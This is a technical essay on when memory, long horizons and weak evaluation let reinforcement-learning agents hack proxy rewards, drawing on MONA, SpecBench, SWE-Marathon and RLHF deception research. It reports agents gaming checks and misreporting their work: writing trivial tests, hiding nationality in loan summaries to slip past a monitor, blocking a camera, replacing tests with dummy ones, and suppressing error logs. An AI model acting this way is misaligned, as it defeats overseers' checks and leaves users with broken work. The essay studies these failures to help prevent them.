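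In this example, a clock would work as well as a full memory, because the agent could go left at the first step and right when it returns. A full memory becomes more useful than a clock when chance affects the run. Suppose a random push sends the agent into one of the rooms, and the agent then chooses where to go second. Count each room as one state and measure entropy in bits, so that a run scores 1 if it covers both rooms and 0 if it covers the same room twice. An agent that remembers the first room scores 1 every time. A memoryless agent averages 0.5 whatever it does, because its second room matches the first in half the runs.

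Mutti and colleagues prove that a deterministic history-dependent policy can always achieve the best expected single-run entropy. Memoryless policies fall short if the best of them has to randomize in some state the agent reaches. It randomizes there because the right action depends on the history, which it can't use.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this, but they compare history-dependent policies only with memoryless policies that lack a clock. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that for some single-run objectives, adding a clock to a memoryless policy improves the best attainable score, and using the full history improves it further.

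Finding the best history-dependent policy can be very hard. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for single-run entropy, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Santos and colleagues give a simpler proof for a wider class of single-run objectives. In their construction, the agent goes through a series of numbers and includes or skips each one, and its penalty is the squared difference between the total and a target. Finding a policy with no penalty requires finding a subset of the numbers that adds up to the target, which is a well-known hard problem.

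Each number in this construction has its own state, so the agent needs no memory to carry out the solution. The problem is hard because the cost depends on all the choices together. NP-hardness also applies to the worst case, and particular exploits can be easy to find, such as the call counter, which takes only a few lines of code.

### The best of several attempts

Developers often score a language model on only the best of several attempts at a problem. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows that memory can raise this score.

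In the main example, an agent has two attempts and chooses between a safe and a risky action in each. The safe action earns 1/2 but sometimes fails and earns nothing. Suppose it fails with probability 0.1. The risky action earns 1 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise.

Without memory, the best plan is to play safe once and take the risk once. The risky attempt scores 1 with probability 0.25. If it fails, the safe attempt still scores 0.5 with probability 0.9. The expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Randomizing between plans doesn't help, since it only averages their scores.

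An agent with memory can play safe first and take the risk only if the safe play succeeds. After a success, which has probability 0.9, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. After a failure, it plays safe again, for an expected score of 0.45. Its overall expected score is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075.

The two plans differ only after a failed first attempt, which happens one time in ten. Playing safe is then worth 0.45 instead of 0.25, so the total gain is 0.02. In other problems the gain is larger. Poiani and colleagues prove that when the number of attempts is large, the best policy with memory can score about 24% higher than the best one without, even if the memoryless agent knows which attempt it is on.

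The agent needs to track only its current state, its place in the sequence of attempts, the best result so far, and the reward it has earned in the current attempt. A good earlier result makes a gamble safe, because a failed gamble can't lower the best result. Finding the exact best policy is again NP-hard, but an algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the best score in polynomial time.

### When a higher score is gaming

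A higher score is gaming only if the behavior that earns it does not serve the designer's purpose. If a mathematician wants one valid proof and can check each attempt, failed attempts do no harm, and gambling after a partial success is better performance. Remembering which room comes next is also better performance if the designer wants every run to cover the building. But a call counter in ImpossibleBench is always an exploit, because any program that passes the altered tests violates the specification.

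The best-of-two score could be a poor proxy if users rely on both attempts and the true objective is the total reward from the two.

| Plan | Best of two (proxy) | Total reward (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 0.495 | 0.90 |
| Safe, then risky | 0.5875 | 0.70 |
| Safe, then risky only after a success | 0.6075 | 0.72 |
| Risky twice | 0.4375 | 0.50 |

The proxy ranks "safe, then risky" above "safe twice", and the true objective reverses that order, so the proxy is hackable even without memory. Memory raises the best proxy score, but also raises the true return of the proxy-optimal plan from 0.70 to 0.72, because the agent gambles less often.

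Memory can do real damage in other cases. Suppose a security robot patrols one wing of a museum, returns to a central hub and then patrols either wing. The first wing is picked at random, and the robot chooses the second. The valuables are in the left wing, so the true objective gives one point if the second patrol goes left. The proxy gives the same point, plus two more if the robot covers both wings.

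| Second patrol | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 1 |
| Left or right, by coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| The wing not yet patrolled | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A memoryless robot that goes left with probability q earns the bonus half the time, whatever q is. Its proxy score is 1 + q and its true score is q, so the two objectives rank all memoryless policies in the same order. A memoryless robot that fully optimizes the proxy always goes left, as the owner wants.

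A robot that remembers the first wing can earn the bonus every time by going to the other one. This raises the best proxy score from 2 to 2.5, but the robot that achieves it has a true score of only 0.5 instead of 1. Memory therefore makes an unhackable pair of objectives hackable, even though memoryless robots can randomize and can tell which patrol they are on. Memory could not have this effect if the bonus depended only on the current state and action.

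### What a Markov reward cannot express

Designers often cannot avoid such problems by replacing a history-based score with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward often cannot express the same task. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Identifying only the best policy is easier, but training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

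Part of their paper covers tasks with several objectives. A single Markov reward can express such a task only if it amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Such a reward generally can't express the task of maximizing the lowest of several returns, or of maximizing one return while keeping another above a threshold.

However, memory doesn't necessarily help with these tasks. Suppose an agent chooses twice between earning a point for speed and earning a point for accuracy, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. Skalse and Abate define such rules on expected returns. An agent that tosses a coin for each choice averages one point of each kind, so it scores 1, the highest possible score. If each run is scored separately instead, half of the coin-tossing agent's runs earn two points of the same kind and score 0, so its average falls to 0.5. An agent that remembers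 its first choice can make the other choice second and still score 1 every time.

A Markov reward also can't express most attitudes to risk. For example, a designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The usual way to represent this is to apply a curved function to the total return of each run, so that extra points count for less and less. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs in the same order have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the curved score. Memory can help with risk-sensitive scores, because whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

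Skalse and Abate also discuss "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. No single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. But in any one environment, a Markov reward can express the example above, for instance by penalizing every state from which the agent can't return. Memory therefore doesn't help with a modal task in a single environment whose state the agent fully sees.

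Memory may thus give an agent no new way to exploit an objective, even when no Markov reward can express that objective. Memory matters when the score of a single run depends on how the events in that run combine.

### Adding the evaluator's record to the state

Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their result on risk. If an environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can produce any curve, because each final state identifies the whole path that led to it.

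Designers and analysts can give any environment this property by adding a record of the run to the state:

1. Replace each state s with a pair (s, m), where m is the information from the past that the evaluator needs for the score.
2. Update m after every step by a fixed rule.
3. Pay no reward until the end of the run, and then pay the score calculated from m.

The history-based score is now an ordinary reward on a larger set of states. A memoryless policy that takes both s and m as input can therefore do as well as any history-dependent policy.

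The record can be small or large, depending on the score.

| Score | What the agent has to track |
|---|---|
| Two contradictory tests | Whether this is the first or second call |
| Patrol bonus | Which wing came first |
| Best of several attempts | Best result so far and reward in the current attempt |
| Single-run entropy | How often it has visited each state |

Mutti and colleagues store the whole history in the state. Santos and colleagues replace it with running totals of how often the agent has taken each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The totals are easier to update, but the number of possible records still grows very quickly with the length of the run.

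Santos and colleagues use a planner that searches ahead from the current state and record, so it doesn't have to work through all these records in advance. They compared its single-run scores with those of the policy that is best when visits are averaged over infinitely many runs. The planner did better in eight of nine experiments and tied in the ninth. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison policy was optimized for a different objective.

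Agents can also learn what to record. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that update an internal state after each observation. If this state can hold the whole history, the agent can imitate any history-dependent policy. Kar and colleagues train the rule for updating the state together with the rule for choosing actions, both to increase the reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the same training could teach an agent to keep the information that an exploit requires.

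The exploit therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can track the evaluator's record. The security robot needs only one bit of memory, but that bit must store which wing it patrolled first. Remembering thousands of other details would not help it. A robot with no memory could also earn the bonus every time if a sign in the hub showed which wing it had already patrolled.

Some designers write the record down, for example as a small automaton called a reward machine. This makes it easier to see what an agent would have to know to exploit the score. Tests on agents that lack this information can be misleading. The patrol proxy, for instance, agrees perfectly with the true objective for every robot that can't tell which wing came first.

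## The case that long tasks and weak evaluation are to blame, not memory

The security robot shows that memory can create an exploit, but most exploits by real agents may have other causes. Training that rewards an agent for distant consequences can teach it to set up an exploit several steps ahead. Large tasks leave room for exploits because tests cover only a small part of the work. A longer search is also more likely to find an exploit, and it keeps exploits that score well.

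Agents on long tasks also accumulate more history, so memory would correlate with exploits even if it didn't contribute to them. To separate the effect of memory from the effects of task length and weak evaluation, an experiment has to change one of the three and hold the others fixed.

### Cutting off credit for later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of the first type. They changed how far back credit for a reward reaches but kept the rewards and the agent's inputs the same.

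They distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient on their own. The vacuum that dumps its dustbin is an example, because dumping earns nothing until the robot vacuums up the dirt again.

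Ordinary reinforcement learning favors dumping because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) instead credits each action only with the reward for its own step. The researchers split each recorded run into single steps and apply the usual training update, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Under MONA, dumping and waiting in a clean room both earn nothing.

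An agent that gets no credit for later rewards may not learn to plan. MONA therefore adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later to the reward for each step. An overseer who wants a clean room would approve of waiting, which breaks the vacuum's tie. This approval has to be a prediction, because if it depended on what actually happened later, it would bring the later rewards back into training.

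### Easy tests and slanted summaries

Two of the three test environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step runs. In the first environment, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. Another model scores the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it.

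After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was writing trivial tests. When a problem asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the agents' own tests but lower scores on separate, high-quality tests.

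In the second environment, the agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, but cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The agent gains 1 point for the rewarded decision and loses 1 for the other, so an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

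MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinarily trained agents scored higher, although both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. Ordinary training had taught the agents to convey nationality through tone. For example, one agent described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

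### A blocked camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step.

Suppose the intended behavior takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20. The proxy returns are then 0.94 and 1.80. The true objective subtracts a point for the second box, so its returns are 0.94 and −0.20. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has no reason to block the camera, because the extra steps lose points and the second box is too many steps away to count.

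Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the original experiment's published data:

| Training method | Exploit | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of steps over which the agent optimized, and found that longer horizons made the exploit more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimize over a longer horizon before the exploit appeared. MONA also removed the exploit from an agent that started out using it every time, so it can work even after an agent has discovered the exploit.

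A low rate of exploits can also mean that an agent has learned too little to exploit anything. Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained classifier and observed no exploits, but the best agent showed the intended behavior in only 11.9% of runs. These were short pilot experiments, mostly with a single training run per setting.

Another variation shows that short-sighted training isn't enough to prevent gaming. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent still optimized only one step, but because the approval now gave it credit for a later outcome, it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would take nationality into account.

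### What these agents could remember

Both training methods gave the agent the same access to its past:

- In the programming task, it saw the problem and its own tests when it wrote the program.
- In the loan task, it saw its own summary when it made the decision, but not the original application.
- In Camera Dropbox, it saw the whole grid, including any box in front of the camera.

The tests and summaries differed only because the two methods had taught the agents to write different things. Ordinary training led to exploits and MONA didn't, so access to the past was not enough to produce them. Camera Dropbox also shows that a multi-step exploit doesn't require memory, because the grid contains everything the agent needs to choose its next move.

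This is strong evidence that credit for later rewards causes multi-step exploits in these environments. It doesn't measure how much memory contributes, because the researchers never varied how much memory the agents had.

### Large programs with few tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on task size from 30 programming tasks, which range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Coding agents can run visible tests, which check features one at a time. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together, as the written specification requires. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates.

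The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it has more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The larger tasks also had much thinner tests. Dividing the average program size by the average number of visible tests gives:

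| Reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

A wider gap on large tasks could therefore come from their size, their limited tests, or the longer history an agent builds up while working on them.

The gap also includes ordinary failures. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked alone but not in combination. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. Even honest agents would probably show a wider gap on larger programs, because more parts have to work together.

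Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a C compiler task grew by 25 points. Thin testing therefore explains only part of the gap.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers more direct evidence about evaluation. Language-model agents worked through chains of up to seven dependent steps. Exploits became much more common in chains of five steps, then leveled off or declined slightly in longer ones. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can't confirm its own work. If accumulated history were the main cause, the rate should have kept rising at six and seven steps. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length, so small changes in the rate are weak evidence.

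Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit, for example by restricting file access and checking each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These changes did not alter the agents' memory, so weak evaluation matters even when memory stays the same.

In another comparison, the tasks became harder but the available exploits stayed the same. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, so shortcuts saved more work. The agents also had more history in their context by the end, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that history from the effect of the work saved.

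### More search

Search can find exploits without memory. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an exploit that outscores all honest work, the best of 10 independent attempts is an exploit about 10% of the time. With 100 attempts, this rises to 63%.

In *SpecBench*, a search program called AIDE repeatedly prompted a coding agent to improve earlier versions of its code. On the C compiler task, one version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line lookup table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it for its higher visible score.

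Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study of code for graphics processors, in which many changes sped up a small piece of code but not the full workload. The difference between the success rates on the small piece and the full workload grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. Each step built on earlier code and results, so agents that searched longer also had more history.

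The benchmark's three search methods also gave agents different histories. AIDE shows the agent the path that led to the current version, but not parallel branches. The other two methods follow a single chain of revisions, and one of them keeps the best version so far. The gap was widest under AIDE for one coding agent and under the best-version method for another. Because the methods also differ in how they branch and select, these results don't isolate the effect of memory.

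### Exploit attempts in very long runs

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest runs. It is a benchmark of 20 software tasks that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents took some step toward an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs and submitted work containing a clear bypass in 10.2%. None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward. These figures don't include exploits that left no trace in the records.

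Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software on many machines. After about 25 steps, it concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible. The grader would restore the original tests before building the program, so the model wrote a build script that would then erase those tests and add 3,005 dummy ones, just above the 3,000 passes the grader required. An integrity check on the tests and tools set the reward to zero.

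The exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (units of text) as honest runs on the same tasks. Long tasks may therefore encourage exploits mainly because completing them honestly takes many tokens.

The agents' context windows ranged from 197,000 to 1 million tokens, and their software summarized old material in different ways. GPT-5.5 had a window of 400,000 tokens in OpenAI's Codex and 1 million in a program called Terminus 2. In a sample of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 24% of its failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2. But the median run used 4.8 million tokens in Codex and only 0.4 million in Terminus 2, and the two programs have different prompts and tools, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger memory causes more exploits.

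None of these studies varied memory on its own:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What happened to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | How far back credit reaches | Same access under both methods |
| Thaman | Chain length, difficulty, safeguards | History grew with length and difficulty |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task size, visible tests, search | History grew with search and differed between methods |
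| Desai and colleagues | Tasks, models, agent software | Differed along with models and software |

### What a later step needs from an earlier one

Even when credit for later rewards teaches an agent a multi-step exploit, the agent has to carry out the steps in order and make each one fit the ones before. The information it needs to do this can be in the environment rather than in its memory. A box in front of the camera shows that the next move is safe, and the Kubernetes build script would have run even if the agent had forgotten writing it.

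In the loan task, the summary was the only information passed from the first step to the second. Without it, the agent would have known nothing about the applicant and could only have guessed. The exploit therefore required memory, and the agent learned what to store there through ordinary training.

To test how much the exploit depended on the agent reading its own summaries, Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a frozen model. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agent, because a negative summary can lead any reader to reject the loan. Later, the agent scored much better, so it had learned to get information from its summaries that the frozen model missed.

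Habit can sometimes replace memory. In the programming task, an agent that always wrote the same trivial test for a given problem could learn to write a program that passes it, even if it couldn't see the test while writing the program. The model's weights would then link the two steps. This would be less reliable if the agent's tests varied from run to run.

More memory can also turn a multi-step exploit into a single-step one, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits. If the loan agent could still see the original application when making its decision, it could read the nationality directly, and the reward for that one decision would train it to do so, even under MONA. The protection in this task therefore depended on what the agent could no longer see, as well as on how far back credit reached.

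## What changes when the agent or the evaluator sees only part of the situation

In the loan task, the agent had to decide without seeing the original application. Seeing only part of the state is called partial observability, and the theorem that memory adds nothing does not cover it.

When an agent sees only part of its situation, memory can help it tell similar-looking states apart. An evaluator can also have a partial view, for example when a person judges an agent only by its final report, and an agent may be able to exploit that even without memory.

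### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds observations to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. Each state produces each observation with some probability, and the agent receives the observation instead of the state. A memoryless agent acts only on its current observation.

Suppose the robot vacuum has a dirt sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the room is equally likely to be dirty or clean. One "dirty" reading raises the probability of dirt to 80%. A second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the robot then vacuums, the probability falls to zero, and another "dirty" reading must be a sensor error. A robot without memory has to treat all three readings alike.

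The probabilities of the possible states, given the history, form the agent's belief state. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b to b′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all s.

The sum gives the probability of each next state under the old belief, and the factor in front weights that probability by how likely the state makes the observation. The agent then rescales the results to add up to one.

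*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard result that the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. Beliefs also change according to fixed probabilities, so they form their own Markov decision process.

A version of the occupancy theorem therefore holds for belief states. If the proxy and the true objective are both sums of rewards for single states and actions, the expected reward at each step depends only on the belief and the action. An agent that acts on its belief state can then attain every combination of scores that an agent with a full history can, so memory helps only by letting the agent keep track of its belief.

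### How much a memoryless agent can lose

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proved that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Its example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. Action A earns R in one state and loses R in the other, and B does the opposite. The action that earns R moves the agent to the other state, while the action that loses R leaves it where it is.

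An agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake. If its first action is wrong, it stays in the same state and its next action is right, as is every action after that. With R = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the expected returns are:

| Agent | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the same action | −9 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 0 |
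| Alternates between A and B | 9 |
| Sees the state | 10 |

No memoryless policy does better than the coin tosses. Raising R widens the gap without limit, but rescaling the rewards would widen any gap. It matters more that the memoryless agent's best return stays at zero however large R is.

The example also shows that randomizing can help when part of the state is hidden. An agent that sees the whole state can always get the best score without randomizing, but here both deterministic memoryless policies do much worse than choosing by coin toss.

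Losses this large are not typical. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard.

### Agents with a few bits of memory

Keeping an exact belief state can take a lot of memory and computation, and many tasks don't require it. A finite-memory controller has a fixed number of internal states, a rule for choosing actions from the current observation and internal state, and a rule for updating the internal state. The alternating agent needs two internal states, or one bit, which it flips at every step.

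One bit of memory can be enough even when the agent has to keep it for a long time. In the T-maze, a standard test, an agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor that shows which way to turn at the end. In a longer corridor, the agent has to hold the bit for longer but doesn't need more bits.

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) treats memory as part of the environment. The agent sees the contents of its memory with each observation and has extra actions for writing to that memory. A policy that depends only on what the agent currently sees can then use information from the past, as it can when a designer adds the evaluator's record to the state.

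In one task, an agent earns a point by reaching a cookie. Until the agent presses a button, a downward force turns 90% of its upward moves into downward ones. The agent can't see whether the force is on, but one bit of memory is enough to record it. However, two standard learning algorithms did not consistently learn to use a bit that the agent could write freely. The agent could record that the force was off without having pressed the button, and then act on the false record. Agents learned better with a memory that could store only observations they had made.

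Any agent with a spare bit has enough memory for an exploit that needs one bit, but training may not teach the agent to store the right information there.

### Two constructed examples

Singh and colleagues considered only one objective. The following two examples, constructed for illustration, add a true objective that differs from the proxy.

In the first example, a robot goes through two rooms that look the same, and it can clean or skip each one. An inspector checks only the first room and gives 1 point if it is clean. Cleaning a room uses energy, which subtracts 0.3 points. The owner wants both rooms clean, so the true objective gives 1 point for each clean room.

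A memoryless robot must clean both rooms with the same probability q. Its proxy score is q − 0.6q = 0.4q and its true score is 2q, so the two objectives rank memoryless policies in the same order. It maximizes its proxy score by always cleaning both rooms. With one bit of memory, the robot can clean the first room and skip the second. This raises its proxy score from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers its true score from 2 to 1.

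Memory makes this pair of objectives hackable even though the robot is allowed to randomize and both objectives are sums of rewards for single states and actions. Numbers on the doors would have the same effect, because they would let a robot without memory skip the unchecked room too.

In the second example, a software agent has two steps in which it should back up a computer and then install an update. The screen looks the same before and after the backup. Backing up and then installing scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's objective. At either step, the agent can mark the job as done, which ends the run and scores 0.6 on the proxy but 0 on the owner's objective. Any other sequence of actions scores 0 on both.

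A memoryless agent can complete the intended task, backing up and then installing the update, only by chance. If it is equally likely to back up or install at each step, it succeeds a quarter of the time. It gets its highest proxy score by always marking the job as done. An agent that remembers making the backup can install the update next and score 1, so doing the task becomes the best way to raise the proxy score.

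| Example | Best proxy score without memory | True score of that policy | Best proxy score with memory | True score of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Backup and update | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Extra memory never lowers the best proxy score an agent can attain because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, the agent can always ignore it. But extra memory can raise or lower the true score. In the two rooms, the owner was protected because the agent couldn't tell the checked room from the unchecked one, and memory removed that protection. In the backup task, the agent could take the shortcut without memory but needed memory to do the work honestly.

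### What memory does to trained agents

Trained agents often fall short of the best attainable score, and adding memory can make training harder. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten simple games, each in a version that shows the whole state and a version that hides part of it. The pairs make it possible to measure two effects separately:

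- The observability gap is how much worse an agent with memory does when part of the state is hidden.
- The memory bias is how much an agent's score changes when it gets a memory in the fully visible version.

In theory, memory makes no difference to the best score in the fully visible version of the games, but in the experiments all seven types of memory lowered the average score in that version. Scores on the partly hidden games alone would not have revealed this. Two types of memory scored 0.469 and 0.471 on those games, but the first had a 0.090 smaller observability gap and a 0.091 more negative memory bias. It was better at recovering the hidden information but made the agent worse in other ways.

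A possible reason is "value smearing". In the fully visible games, only the present matters for future rewards, but the agents' estimates of those rewards also depended heavily on the first two-thirds of the game. Adding noise to a single past image could change an agent's actions much later.

These results come from small agents that learned games from images, in experiments that did not measure reward hacking or include language models. They still show that a comparison between agents with and without memory can confuse how much an agent has learned with how inclined it is to exploit a proxy. An agent with memory may exploit the proxy less often simply because it has learned less. Repeating the comparison with the whole state visible would help separate these explanations.

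### Feedback from an evaluator with a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the agent sees the whole state and the evaluator doesn't. It focuses on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm infers a score from their choices, and the agent trains on that score.

The evaluator sees only the observations from a run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The apparent return of a run is its expected true return under that belief:

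G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′.

Here, s is the sequence of states in the actual run, O(s) is what the evaluator sees of it, B is the evaluator's belief, and G is the true return. The evaluator usually prefers the run with the higher apparent return, especially when the difference is large. The probability of preferring one run is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is that run's apparent return minus the other's and β measures how consistent the evaluator's choices are.

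With enough comparisons, these probabilities reveal every difference in apparent return. An algorithm built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything treats the apparent return as the true return, so training maximizes J_obs, the average apparent return, instead of J, the average true return.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and if it hides a failure this way, it loses another point.

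If only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers the two possibilities equally likely, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
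| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and in a simulation of this case the trained agent hid them. With these rewards, hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than logging them as long as the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/6.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example, an agent earns 1 point for installing the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which subtracts 1 point because it annoys the evaluator.

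Suppose NumPy also installs successfully half the time, and when the log mentions only Python, the evaluator assigns just a 10% chance that NumPy was installed quietly. Installing quietly has a true return of 3 but an apparent return of 0.75. Installing with detailed logging has a return of 2.5 by both measures, so RLHF selects it, and the agent gives up 0.5 of true return to show that it did the work. If the evaluator instead assigns a 90% chance to a quiet success, RLHF selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy, which has an apparent return of 5.5 but a true return of 1.

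### Why one of two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues define these failures generally. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of policy π.

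Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows:

- deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher average apparent return;
- overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower average true return.

The agent that hides CUDA errors shows deceptive inflation, and the agent that turns on detailed logging shows overjustification.

The theorem compares a policy π that is best by apparent return with a policy π* that is best by true return. If neither policy is also best by the other measure, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

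E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π looks better than π* but has a lower true return, the right-hand side is larger for π than for π*. The left-hand side must be larger too, so π has a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. If π looks better and has a higher overestimation error, that is deceptive inflation. If it has a lower true return and a lower underestimation error, that is overjustification.

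The link to RLHF assumes that each state always produces the same observation, the evaluator's choices follow the formula above, the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, and training finds a policy that is fully optimal for the apparent return. The theorem also assumes that the best-looking policy is not truly the best. It classifies the ways training can then go wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it reduces true return.

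A partial view also does no harm if the evaluator's beliefs are accurate enough. Lang and colleagues prove that the average apparent return equals the average true return if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and the environment and reasons perfectly from them, a case they call unrealistic. For example, an evaluator who knows that an agent hides every error will not treat a clean log as evidence that the agent made none.

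### How far the result depends on the agent's memory

The agents in these examples need no memory because they see the whole state, including what they have already installed. Lang and colleagues assume that the agents' policies are Markov, but the proof of the theorem uses only average returns and errors, so the theorem also holds for agents with memory.

Memory can still change which exploits are available, because the apparent return depends on the evaluator's impression of the whole log. The apparent return can therefore be a non-Markov objective even if the true return is a sum of rewards for single states.

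In a constructed example, an agent does two jobs, each of which fails half the time, and it can report each failure in its log or hide it. The true return is 1 point for each success and −1 for each hidden failure. If the log shows one failure, the evaluator trusts it and assumes that the other job succeeded, so the apparent return is 1. If the log shows no failures, the evaluator is suspicious and gives it 0.5. A log with two failures gets 0.

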